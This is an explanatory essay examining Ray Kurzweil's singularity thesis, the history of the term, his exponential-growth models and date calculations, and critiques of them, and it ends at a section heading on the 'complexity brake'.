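# Kurzweil's singularity thesis and the hype cycle around artificial intelligence

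## Who Kurzweil is, and what "singularity" and "hype cycle" mean

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and writer who forecast in 1999 that computers would match human intelligence by 2029 and then surpass it. He later set 2045 as the year of what he calls the Singularity, a period of technological change so fast that it breaks the continuity of human history. Both dates rest on the law of accelerating returns, the claim that technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next. Some critics expect this growth to slow, or doubt that more computing power will produce intelligence. Others point to the history of artificial intelligence (AI), in which expectations have several times far exceeded results and then collapsed. The consultancy Gartner charted this pattern for new technologies in general as the "hype cycle".

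Kurzweil, born in New York in 1948, came to forecasting from engineering. In 1974 he founded a company whose software could recognise print in any ordinary typeface. He explained in the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009) that it looked for features that stay the same across typefaces. A capital A, for example, has a closed triangle at the top, an opening at the bottom and a crossbar between them. A 1976 machine combined the software with a scanner and a speech synthesiser to read books aloud to blind people. The musician Stevie Wonder was its first customer, and his complaints about electronic instruments led Kurzweil to build synthesisers. Another of his companies released a speech-recognition program in 1987, and Google hired him in December 2012 to work on machine learning and language. He told Edge in *The Singularity* that he took up forecasting because most inventors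 fail when their product is ready before the market is, so he began to model how fast the parts would improve.

His books on AI are these:

- *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) is a history of AI with forecasts, among them that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998.
- *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains the law of accelerating returns and scenarios for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099.
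- *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) is the full statement of the thesis, with the date 2045.
- *How to Create a Mind* (2012) is a theory of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, as a hierarchy of pattern recognisers that engineers could copy.
- *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) is an update, in which he keeps both 2029 and 2045.

The chess forecast came true in 1997, and successes like that considerably improved his reputation. *'Human' machines*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of the 1999 book, assured readers that Kurzweil "is not given to hype".

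### Where the word "singularity" comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity grows without limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. The word's use in describing history goes back to an obituary of John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend about accelerating technical progress, which seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Kurzweil quotes the sentence as von Neumann's own words, but it is Ulam's paraphrase and doesn't mention intelligent machines.

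The idea of machines that design better machines came from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In an early version, Good (1962) imagined engineers who build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, then one with that of a baby Newton. They teach this last machine how it is made and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) turned this into a short argument. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a still better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

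The argument works only if improvements do not get harder faster than the machines get cleverer, and Good's definition does not guarantee this. Suppose each redesign adds only half as much as the one before. The gains are then 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and their total never exceeds 2, so the machine can improve itself forever without an explosion. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, and he was wrong, at least about the date.

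Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected the word "singularity" to Good's mechanism. He used the word in a magazine article in 1983 and a novel in 1986, but his later paper for a NASA symposium spread more widely. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, by any of four routes: computers that "wake up", networks that do, close links between people and machines, and improvements to the human brain itself. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, and thought that without it fast progress would bring only a glut of technical riches. He also stressed, as Good had not, that after such an event "our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers had noticed this first, because they could no longer see what to write about the far future.

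The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to AI enthusiasts that they had been promising such things for thirty years, always within the next thirty. Vinge therefore gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030. He also described how it might fail to happen. Hardware performance would level off early in the 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work needed to keep improving it.

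In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) defined the Singularity as technological change so rapid and profound that it is "a rupture in the fabric of human history". He differed from Vinge in two ways. He wrote that the growth rates stay finite and only look infinite to people with unaided brains. He also expected people to merge with the machines, so that civilisation after the Singularity would still be human, whereas Vinge had compared humans in that position to rabbits.

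"Singularity" now covers three claims. The first, which Ulam reported, is that technological change keeps getting faster. Most of Kurzweil's graphs are about this claim, and anyone can check it against data. The second, Good's, is that machines will improve themselves at a growing pace. Chips could keep getting better for decades without this happening, and it could happen even after they stopped. The third, Vinge's, is that people today cannot predict anything beyond a certain point, just as nobody outside a black hole can see past its event horizon.

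These meanings of "singularity" fit together less well than the shared name suggests. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that they undermine one another, because Kurzweil extends present trends past the arrival of self-improving machines, whereas on Good's account the trends should turn sharply upwards at that point, and on Vinge's nobody can project them at all. Kurzweil's own description has also changed. In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) held that people can reason about life after the Singularity, as physicists reason about black holes they have never entered. In later remarks, printed in BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, he described it as the point where "we no longer have control of AI" and as something people cannot even imagine. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the world was already in the singularity, but he described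 it as one continuous exponential with no decisive tipping point, which is accelerating change rather than the rupture that Kurzweil dates to 2045.

### What dates from 1999 and what came later

Kurzweil's 1999 book has scenarios for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, but none for 2045. He expected a supercomputer to match the computing power of one human brain in 2009, and a computer costing $4,000 to do so in 2019. In 2029, $1,000 would buy the power of a thousand brains. He also predicted that machines would imitate human conversation with occasional, disputed success around 2019 and routinely in 2029, and that humans and computers would have merged by 2099.

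The date 2045 first appears in the 2005 book. Kurzweil calls human-level machines "just the precursor" to the Singularity, which comes when machines with access to their own design improve too fast for unaided people to follow. He chose 2045 because he calculated that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. According to the summary of his reasoning in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he ruled out the early 2030s because the expansion of intelligence would not yet be profound enough. The two dates therefore need separate tests, since human-level machines could arrive in 2029 as predicted without a Singularity following in 2045.

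### Kinds of growth

A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount in every period, and exponentially if it is multiplied by the same factor in every period. Thirty steps of one add up to 30, whereas doubling one thirty times gives about a billion. Kurzweil's favourite illustrations show how late exponential growth becomes visible. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) describes a lake owner who goes on holiday when lily pads cover less than 1% of the water. He returns a few weeks later to find the whole lake covered, because seven doublings multiply the pads by 128.

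Doubling time is the time such a quantity takes to double. If it is T years, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t years. With a doubling time of one year, it grows by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, in ten years. With a doubling time of two years, it grows by a factor of 2^5, or 32, over the same period. Computers that double in power every year would therefore gain 32 times as much power in a decade as computers that double every two years, and about a thousand times as much in two decades.

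Kurzweil thinks computing grows double exponentially, meaning that the rate of growth itself grows exponentially and the doubling time keeps shrinking. A quantity growing this way is still finite at every date. Kurzweil's Singularity is therefore not what mathematicians call a finite-time singularity, which is growth such as 1/(T − t). That quantity equals 0.1 ten years before the date T, 1 a year before and 365 a day before, and is undefined at T.

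Growth that starts out exponential and then levels off at a limit follows an S-curve, also called logistic growth. Suppose a lake has room for 1,000 lily pads and starts with one, and the pads spread more slowly as space runs out. After five of the original doubling times there are 31 pads, where pure doubling would give 32. After ten there are 506 rather than 1,024, and after fifteen there are 970 rather than 32,768. Early on, no measurement of ordinary accuracy could tell the two curves apart, which is why people can look at the same data on technology and disagree about what comes next. Kurzweil accepts that any single technology levels off in this way, but he expects a new one to take over each time.

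Moore's law is the best-known example of exponential growth in technology. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, observed in the 1970s that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. At that pace, the number grows from one million to 32 million in ten years. Kurzweil prefers to track price-performance, the calculations per second that $1,000 buys in constant dollars. The difference matters to his argument because he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 but price-performance to keep rising.

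### Hype, winters and tests of intelligence

The hype cycle is Gartner's curve of expectations for a new technology. Over five phases, expectations rise to a peak, fall into a trough and then climb to a plateau. Kurzweil's graphs instead show what the technology can do, which can differ from what people expect of it. For example, an AI winter is a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall after disappointed expectations, but machines may well keep improving throughout.

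In *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil writes that internet use grew smoothly through the boom and crash in technology shares around 2000, and that only the share prices overshot. He makes the same argument about the AI boom and bust of the 1980s, and calls such cycles "often harbingers of true revolutions". If he is right, neither a crash nor a boom in AI investment would be strong evidence about whether his forecasts are correct.

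In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge converses by text and must tell a machine from a person. Turing left the rules loose, as Kurzweil remarked to the Computer History Museum. A contest around the time of that remark counted a machine as successful if it fooled the judges 30% of the time, which Kurzweil thought too easy. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine able to do the full range of human intellectual work. Definitions vary widely in how broad that range is and whether they compare the machine with an average person or an expert, so a forecast of AGI means little until the forecaster states which definition they mean.

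Kurzweil's accelerating-returns view is that computing power will keep growing exponentially through successive changes of hardware, bringing human-level machines by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045. The limits view is that growth will flatten into an S-curve, or that computing power will keep growing but will not be enough to produce intelligence. The hype-cycle view is that the best guide to the present excitement is the history of earlier periods of excitement, when expectations repeatedly exceeded what the machines could do and then collapsed.

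## Kurzweil's argument from the growth of computing

Kurzweil's forecasts rest on a law about technology, a curve fitted to the history of computing, an estimate of how much computing a brain does, and an argument that the software for intelligence will be ready in time to use the hardware. All four appear in his 2001 essay. His 2005 and 2024 books add 2045 as the date of the singularity and change some of the reasoning.

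### The law step by step

Kurzweil bases the law on feedback. He argues that evolution uses the methods produced in one stage to create the next, so the stages come faster and faster. DNA gave living things a record of what had worked, and later evolution built on that record. He treats technology as a continuation of the same process. Engineers drew the first computers on paper, for example, and now use existing computers to design new ones. He concludes that the "returns" of such a process, such as the speed of a chip or the number of calculations a dollar buys, grow exponentially.

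As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on improving it. Kurzweil calls this a second level of exponential growth, and it is why he expects growth to be double exponential.

Any single method, which Kurzweil calls a paradigm, still follows an S-curve and eventually stops improving, so growth continues only because another method takes over. Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, a page for the fifteenth anniversary of *The Singularity Is Near*, describes how engineers in the 1950s kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could not make them smaller and still hold the vacuum. By then transistors, which replaced them, already had a strong market in portable radios. He thinks that, typically, research money flows to possible replacements as a method matures, and one of them is usually in use in some niche before the old method reaches its limit.

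The usual objection is that exponential growth uses up its resources. Rabbits introduced to Australia multiplied exponentially until food and space ran short. Kurzweil replies that an evolutionary process draws on its own accumulated order, which keeps growing, and on the variety of its surroundings, which for technology means human ingenuity and changing markets. He accepts that matter and energy set a final limit on computation, but calculates that computing will not come near it this century.

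This reply has the same gap as Good's argument. Each generation may be harder to design than the last, and nothing in the law explains why better tools should always make up for the added difficulty. Kurzweil's succession of paradigms is also an observation. By his count, one paradigm has replaced another four times in the history of computing, which is decent evidence that it will happen a fifth time, but feedback alone does not guarantee it.

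He applies the law to progress in general as well as to computing. He claims that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will contain roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. The figure follows if each decade is counted at its final rate, which gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is about 15,000. A bigger problem is that nobody has a unit for a year of progress, so the argument depends mostly on computing, which can be measured.

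### Forty-nine machines

Kurzweil plotted 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by the instructions per second that $1,000 bought, in constant dollars. They belong to five paradigms:

- electromechanical calculators, such as those that counted the 1890 US census
- relay machines, which codebreakers used in the Second World War
- vacuum-tube computers, including the one with which the broadcaster CBS predicted Eisenhower's election
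- machines built from separate transistors, which served the first space launches
- integrated circuits, the chips that Moore's law describes

The vertical axis was logarithmic, so exponential growth at a constant rate would have appeared as a straight line. The points curved upwards because the growth rate was itself increasing. Price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. It had taken ninety years to get the first million instructions per second for $1,000, and he wrote that by 2001 the industry was adding that much every day.

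Kurzweil's doubling time of one year is shorter than the two years of Moore's law because he counts the speed of transistors as well as their number. Twice as many transistors, each running twice as fast, give four times the computing power in two years. He also includes improvements in how designers organise a computer, such as having it work on several instructions at once.

The chart is his best evidence for continuity across paradigms, since four of the five predate the chip. He expected the sixth paradigm to be three-dimensional circuits, because chips were flat, whereas the brain gets its power from slow parts working in parallel throughout a volume. He favoured carbon nanotubes and calculated that a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry would have a million times the power of a human brain. His other candidates were three-dimensional silicon, optical, DNA and quantum computing.

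### The equations

The essay includes a small mathematical model of the law. V stands for the power of computing per unit of cost, W for the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t for time. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to power:

V = C1·W

dW/dt = C2·V

Here dW/dt is the rate at which W grows, and C1 and C2 are constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = C1·C2·W. Because W grows in proportion to its own size, its growth is a plain exponential, which Kurzweil calls "a 'regular Moore's Law'".

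To get the upward bend he adds N, the amount people spend on computing, and lets it grow exponentially too. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to spending times power:

N = e^(k·t)

dW/dt = C2·N·V = C1·C2·e^(k·t)·W

The growth rate of W is no longer constant but rises exponentially with N. The solution is

W = W0·exp[(C1·C2/k)·(e^(k·t) − 1)]

where W0 is the knowledge at the start. This is an exponential of an exponential, as he intended.

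Kurzweil's essay gives a different solution, which reads V = Ca·(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t) after he merges the constants. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so this reduces to Ca·Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²), where the exponent grows with the square of time. That is faster than an exponential but much slower than a double exponential. If the growth rate is 1 in the first decade and 2 in the second, it will be 3 in the third and 4 in the fourth, whereas under a double exponential it would be 4 and then 8. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity*, a survey from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also gives a solution of the form exp(Ct²) and also calls it double exponential. The error doesn't affect Kurzweil's dates, which come from a separate formula that he fitted to the 49 machines.

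These equations have no term for paradigms. Holding C1 constant means assuming that a new method will always be ready when an old one fails.

### The fitted curve

The formula that Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth-century data is

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For the year 2000, the inner exponent is 1, so the outer exponent is 6 × 3.4 − 11 = 9.4, and 10^9.4 is about 2.5 billion calculations per second. The following values come from the same calculation, and the doubling times come from the slope of the curve.

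| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 10.5 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 8 months |

The curve rises by a factor of about 10^14 between 1900 and 2000 and by a factor of nearly 10^17 between 2000 and 2049, so the forecast for half a century contains more growth than the century of data it is based on.

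The curve also fits the model less well than the essay suggests. In the model, the constant k sets both how fast spending grows and how fast the growth rate rises. The fitted curve has a k of about 0.012, which implies that spending grows by 1.2% a year, or 3.4-fold in a century. Actual spending on computers has grown far faster. According to AI Impacts, Kurzweil expected it to rise roughly tenfold between 2005 and 2030, or more than 9% a year. At that pace, his equations would produce a curve that bends upwards much more sharply than the data for the 49 machines. The most likely explanation is that extra spending adds less than proportionally to knowledge, a form of diminishing returns that the model leaves out.

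Comparing the curve with real machines is further complicated because, from 2000 onwards, Kurzweil assumes the kind of calculation that neural networks do. He expected it to cost at least 100 times less than the conventional kind, particularly on special hardware, and he equates this allowance with about six years of growth. It is unclear how he applied it, because the formula has no jump in 2000 and gives his published dates without any extra factor. If the allowance is already in the curve, conventional calculations should run a hundredfold below the curve and reach a given level about six years later.

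### How much computing a brain does

Kurzweil estimates the brain's capacity by counting connections. He takes 100 billion neurons (10^11) with an average of 1,000 connections each (10^3), and assumes that every connection performs 200 calculations per second:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

Ten billion people would then have a combined capacity of 2 × 10^26. On the fitted curve, a thousand dollars buys the capacity of one human brain around 2023 and of the whole human race around 2049. One cent buys the same capacities around 2037 and 2059, respectively.

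Elsewhere in the essay he is less careful, writing that personal computers will match a brain by around 2020 and that $1,000 of computing will match about a thousand brains by 2030. His formula gives roughly a twentieth of a brain for 2020 and 140 brains for 2030. In 2005 Kurzweil halved his estimate of the brain's capacity to 10^16 calculations per second, mentioned that some estimates were a hundred times lower, and moved the date when $1,000 of computing would match a brain to 2020.

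He was right that such revisions matter little to the dates, as long as computing power keeps growing exponentially. If the brain needed a thousand times more computing than he thought, his curve would reach that level in 2032 instead of late 2023. But the dates could still be far off if machines also need something other than more calculations per second, and Kurzweil acknowledged in 2001 that sufficiently powerful hardware was "a necessary but not sufficient condition".

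### Why his curve never reaches infinity

With slightly different assumptions about feedback, the same kind of model produces a finite-time singularity, as the roboticist Hans Moravec showed two years before Kurzweil's essay. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), Moravec assumed that each addition to knowledge (W) multiplies computing power (V), so that V = exp(W). If one discovery halves the work a program has to do and another doubles the circuits that fit on a chip, together they multiply computing power by four.

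If people add to knowledge (W) at a steady rate, then W = t and computing speed (V) grows exponentially, as V = exp(t). If computers do the research instead, and knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, then dW/dt = V = exp(W). The solution is V = −1/t, where t is negative before the singularity, so computing speed becomes infinite at t = 0. The singularity still occurs if people keep working and the machines gradually overtake them.

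Moravec thought V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and searching a larger stock of it may take more computing. When he weakened the assumption to V = exp(√W), the equations still produced an infinity. The infinity disappeared only when he assumed V = W, as Kurzweil does, so this assumption keeps Kurzweil's model finite. Kurzweil called the assumption conservative, on the grounds that independent innovations multiply one another's effects.

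Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, located the boundary more exactly. Let x be a quantity that feeds its own growth and starts at 1. If dx/dt = x, growth is exponential. If dx/dt is x raised to any power above 1, x becomes infinite at a definite time. An exponent closer to 1 only delays this, from t = 10 with an exponent of 1.1 to t = 100 with 1.01. Between these cases lies dx/dt = x(1 + log x), whose solution is the double exponential exp(e^t − 1). It reaches about 6 at t = 1, 600 at t = 2 and 190 million at t = 3, but remains finite at every t.

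Kurzweil gave a reason for expecting growth in this narrow region. In an exchange with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes, he proposed that the value of a network to each user grows with the logarithm of its size. The total value for n users is then n × log n, and this kind of feedback produces double-exponential growth. He also considered infinite information so unlikely that he tentatively ruled out anything faster. That physical judgement is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the law of accelerating returns.

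Sandberg asks why N, the spending, should grow on its own fixed schedule instead of responding to knowledge, W. Kurzweil's own wording of the law suggests that it does respond, since his second step is that people spend more because the technology has improved. If N is proportional to W, the equation becomes dW/dt = c·W², and the exponent of 2 makes W reach infinity in finite time. Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011), in *The singularity as a phase transition (extended abstract)*, point out that the appendix to the 2005 book derives growth of this kind, and that Kurzweil dismisses it because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a universe of finite resources. They think he dismissed it too quickly. They could reject a plain exponential in each of six long data series on storing, sending and processing information, and a curve heading for infinity fitted most of them better than his double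 exponential. They interpret such a curve as a sign that the trend must break before the date when it would become infinite.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper from August 2026, gives Kurzweil's finite curve better support than he gave it himself. It treats self-improvement as a series of separate cycles, in each of which one generation of machines designs the next. If each generation doubles the speed of research and the first cycle takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many cycles fit into four years. But if building new chips always takes at least three months, only a finite number of cycles fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount. The paper proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the cycle time itself shrinks towards zero fast enough. Since this is very unlikely in practice, the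 normal outcome of strong feedback is growth that is faster than exponential but always finite, such as a double exponential.

### Where 2045 comes from

The date of the Singularity needs one more ingredient, the total amount of computing that the world makes each year. AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, reconstructed the calculation from *The Singularity Is Near*:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second.
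2. The world will by then spend about $10^12 a year on computing, which is a billion purchases of $1,000.
3. New machines will therefore add at least 10^26 calculations per second every year, about the capacity of all living human brains.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone will buy 10^26.
5. A year's new machines will then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains, and Kurzweil considers this profound enough to call a singularity.

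AI Impacts objects that the last step is arbitrary. If each year's new machines in the early 2030s match the capacity of all living human brains, it is unclear why that would not already transform human life, or why the transformation would require a billion times more. The group allows that the number might serve as an upper bound, a date by which something disruptive should have happened. The arithmetic strengthens the objection. The factor of a billion is the number of thousand-dollar purchases in a trillion dollars, so step 5 follows from step 4. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy as much computing capacity as the whole human race has in roughly 2045, and no separate reasoning about society or intelligence leads to that date.

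The hardware figures are also not very consistent with each other. Going from 10^17 in the early 2030s to 10^26 in the mid-2040s takes thirty doublings in about thirteen years, or one every five months. The 2001 formula has doubling times of eight to ten months in that period and reaches 10^26 only around 2049. In his 2005 Q&A, Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of a thousand brains by 2030. That is 10^19, a hundred times more than in step 1, so reaching 10^26 by the mid-2040s would require slower growth.

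AI Impacts also found smaller gaps. Kurzweil compares the machines produced in one year with all existing brains, when he should count all the machines in use. The group expects the two machine totals to be similar, however, if hardware lasts only a few years. He also lists advantages of machines over brains, such as accuracy and the ability to run constantly at full capacity, without showing that machines would be better overall.

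### Why he expects the software to follow

Without a suitable program, Kurzweil said, a computer with the capacity of a brain would be just an extremely fast calculator. His main answer was that engineers could copy the brain's design. Researchers could freeze a brain shortly before or after death, he suggested, and scan it one thin slice at a time. Scanners that work from outside the skull were also improving with each generation. By 2030, he thought, billions of robots the size of blood cells could travel through the brain's capillaries and record every relevant connection.

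Kurzweil again bases his timing on exponential trends. In the 2005 book, according to AI Impacts, he claims that the resolution of brain scanning doubles every year, that databases of brain data double about as fast, and that working models follow closely behind the data. By 2005 researchers had models of a couple of dozen brain regions. Kurzweil thought it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, and he expected human-level software by the end of that decade. In a later interview, Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he said that researchers would finish reverse engineering the brain by 2029.

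He supports this with an argument about the size of the human genome. It contains about 800 million bytes, but much of that is repetition, including one sequence that occurs 300,000 times. Kurzweil writes that the whole genome can be compressed to 23 million bytes, less than a common word processor. That is too little to specify each of the brain's 100 trillion connections, so the genome must specify a process in which the brain first wires itself partly at random, then strengthens some connections and loses others as a child interacts with the world. He concludes that the brain's design is no more complex than things engineers already handle.

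The size argument shows that an intelligent system can grow from fairly short instructions plus experience, but not how long people will need to find those instructions. A short program can be very hard to discover, and understanding of the brain may not improve as fast as brain scans do. AI Impacts similarly objects that Kurzweil shows knowledge of the brain is growing fast in some sense but never compares that growth with hardware's, so it remains unclear whether the software would be ready in time. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, disputed the claim that understanding of the brain grows exponentially at all.

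Kurzweil had mentioned another route in 2001, in which engineers might train large neural networks, combined with other methods, to understand language and then let them read "all of the world's literature". He expected computers to be reading on their own by the second decade of the century. But he gave this route only one paragraph, and called reverse engineering the brain "the most compelling scenario".

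### What changed in the 2024 book

Kurzweil's argument about software changed after training on data proved to be the approach that worked. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, he contrasts neural networks with the older approach of writing rules. Rules interfere with one another, and because 10 rules can combine in 1,023 ways and 100 rules in more than 10^30, beyond some point each correction causes new mistakes. A neural network adjusts the strength of its connections until its answers match the examples, and Kurzweil stresses that this lets people "solve problems without understanding them".

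He attributes the long delay to the price of computing. In 1964 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, who was demonstrating a single-layer machine, told him that networks with more layers would overcome its failings. But those networks needed more computing and more examples than anyone could get at the time. By Kurzweil's figures, the amount of computing a dollar bought increased 2.8 billion times between 1969 and 2016, and networks of a hundred layers became practical.

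This repairs the weakest part of the earlier argument, which in 2005 needed hardware and brain science to reach their goals together. If cheap computing and plentiful data are enough to produce the software, the date of 2029 depends mainly on the hardware trend, and slow progress in neuroscience no longer threatens it. But Kurzweil gives up a benefit he had promised. Reverse engineering the brain was supposed to give people a full understanding of how intelligence works, whereas he now describes trained networks as prone to becoming a "black box" that cannot explain its answers.

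Kurzweil also presents the growth of computing differently, without commenting on the change. In 2001 the points on his logarithmic chart curved upwards. In 2024 he describes the trend since 1939 as a roughly straight line, which on a logarithmic chart means exponential growth, not the double exponential growth of 2001. He says price-performance doubles about every sixteen months and calculates that a dollar buys 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. His 2001 formula would have given a factor of about 220,000 by 2023.

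The later of his two dates depends on this much more than the earlier one. If price-performance had started from the formula's level in 2000 and doubled every sixteen months since, a thousand dollars would buy the capacity of one brain, on the 2001 estimate, around 2031, about seven years later than the formula gives. It would buy the capacity of the human race around 2075, about twenty-five years later than the formula gives.

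Kurzweil still dates the Singularity to 2045, but he now describes it differently. The 2005 book predicted that the machines built that year would have a billion times the intelligence of all humans combined. In 2024 he described the Singularity as the point at which people have extended their own minds "many millions-fold" by connecting the outer layers of their brains to remote computers. The smaller factor requires less powerful hardware, but the date now depends on nanotechnology that can link a living brain to a machine.

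## The view that growth slows or that computing power is not enough

Some of Kurzweil's critics expect growth in computing power to level off. Others accept his curve but doubt that cheaper computing will bring intelligent software, a much richer economy or machines that keep improving themselves. In a comment printed in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection from Eden, Moor and colleagues, Vinge considered the critical question to be what level of computing and software superhuman intelligence needs, and whether progress will reach it. If growth stops only after passing that level, the halt does not rule out superhuman intelligence.

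### Exponential curves that level off

Theodore Modis, a physicist who works as a business forecaster, reviewed *The Singularity Is Near* for a forecasting journal and later expanded his criticism. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that natural growth is never exponential for long. It follows the logistic law, under which the growth rate depends both on how much has already grown and on how much room is left:

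X(t) = M/(1 + e^(−α(t − t0)))

Here M is the ceiling, t0 the midpoint and α the steepness. Long before the midpoint, the curve is practically exponential. When it has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the exponential that matched its early stretch exceeds it by p/(1 − p) of the curve's value. This gap is 1% at 1% of the ceiling, 15% at 13% and 100% at the midpoint. Modis considers a 15% gap impossible to overlook, so a trend that still looks exponential should have at least sevenfold growth ahead of it.

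Modis also needs an upper limit on computing's growth to rule out a Singularity. He argues that nothing below about a tenth of its final size can have a serious impact on society, just as a rabbit can still destroy a seedling at that stage. Kurzweil thought in 2005 that computing was reaching the point where its effects become dramatic. If so, Modis reasons, it had only about tenfold growth left, or fourteenfold if it resembled US oil production, which allows the most growth of his examples.

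This estimate was badly wrong. By the figures in Kurzweil's 2024 book, a dollar already bought 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. Modis also expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow at most eightfold after 2012. His latest data point was an Intel processor with about 3 billion transistors, and by 2022 the largest processor had 57 billion on each of its two chips. He required his transistor curve to level off in the late 2020s rather than inferring that ceiling from the data.

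Modis is right that exponential growth ends, but it is very hard to tell where from the early part of a curve. In his own work on world population, a logistic curve fitted to the twentieth century levels off in the twenty-first, while one fitted to the past two thousand years rises to 1,750 billion people around 2700. Modis reconciles the two by suggesting that more S-curves may follow the present one, and Kurzweil defends the growth of computing with the same argument.

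In his reply, which Eden and colleagues also published, Kurzweil complained that Modis had borrowed the point about S-curves from the book he was attacking. Kurzweil said he had never claimed that every exponential trend continues. He argued that car accidents, AIDS cases and national output are not information technologies, that the number of internet users obviously has to stop growing when everyone is online, and that the number of transistors on a chip describes only one paradigm.

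Modis had anticipated part of this, arguing that a chain of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off. Kurzweil called this irrelevant, but he also answered that the physics of matter and energy leaves room for improvement by a factor of trillions. That is a good reason to think the larger curve's ceiling is high, but a weaker reason to expect engineers to approach it on schedule, because physical limits don't determine how long the next method takes to develop.

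How fast price-performance grows depends on when each new paradigm arrives. Suppose each paradigm doubles price-performance ten times in fifteen years and then stops. If a successor is always ready, three paradigms provide thirty doublings in 45 years. If every successor arrives five years late, reaching the same level takes 55 years, and if the delays get longer each time, growth is no longer exponential. Kurzweil leaves such delays out of his equations by holding C1 constant. In its summary of a talk by Kurzweil, the Long Now Foundation (2005) gave the general rule that new paradigms "always arise". By 2012 Kurzweil could point to stacked chips in memory and image sensors as a start on the three-dimensional circuits he had forecast, but these still used silicon transistors and so extended the old paradigm more than they replaced it.

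### Choosing the milestones

Kurzweil also charts major events since the Big Bang and finds that they come closer and closer together. One of the main charts in his 2005 book uses data that Modis had collected, but Modis doesn't think the data are reliable enough to support that conclusion. Modis had combined fifteen lists of turning points, only twelve of which were independent. One list had no dates, so he supplied them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. One of the weaker sources was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Modis grouped the resulting 302 events into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

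To measure change, Modis defined the importance of a milestone as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumed that all 28 milestones were equally important, so a milestone brings twice as much change if the next one comes in half the time. Any crowding of events on the list therefore counts as acceleration, even if it results from how people chose the events. Modis also sees this danger, since people remember recent events better than distant ones. An acquaintance had told him that Facebook belonged on the list beside the internet.

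Modis fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to the milestones anyway. On the exponential curve, the next milestones were due in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. By 2022 there would be one every six days, with infinite change less than a year later. The logistic curve put the next milestone in 2033 and the following one in 2078. His later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, reported that none of the milestones due by 2018 on the exponential curve had appeared. He suggested that the 2033 milestone could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

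The exponential extrapolation of these milestones has clearly failed. But Kurzweil never forecast infinite change for 2022, and the logistic curve has not passed a hard test either. If AI is the next milestone, its arrival date is a matter of judgment, and a date in the early 2020s would fall halfway between the two forecasts. The milestones are therefore equally poor evidence for and against Kurzweil.

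### The complexity brake

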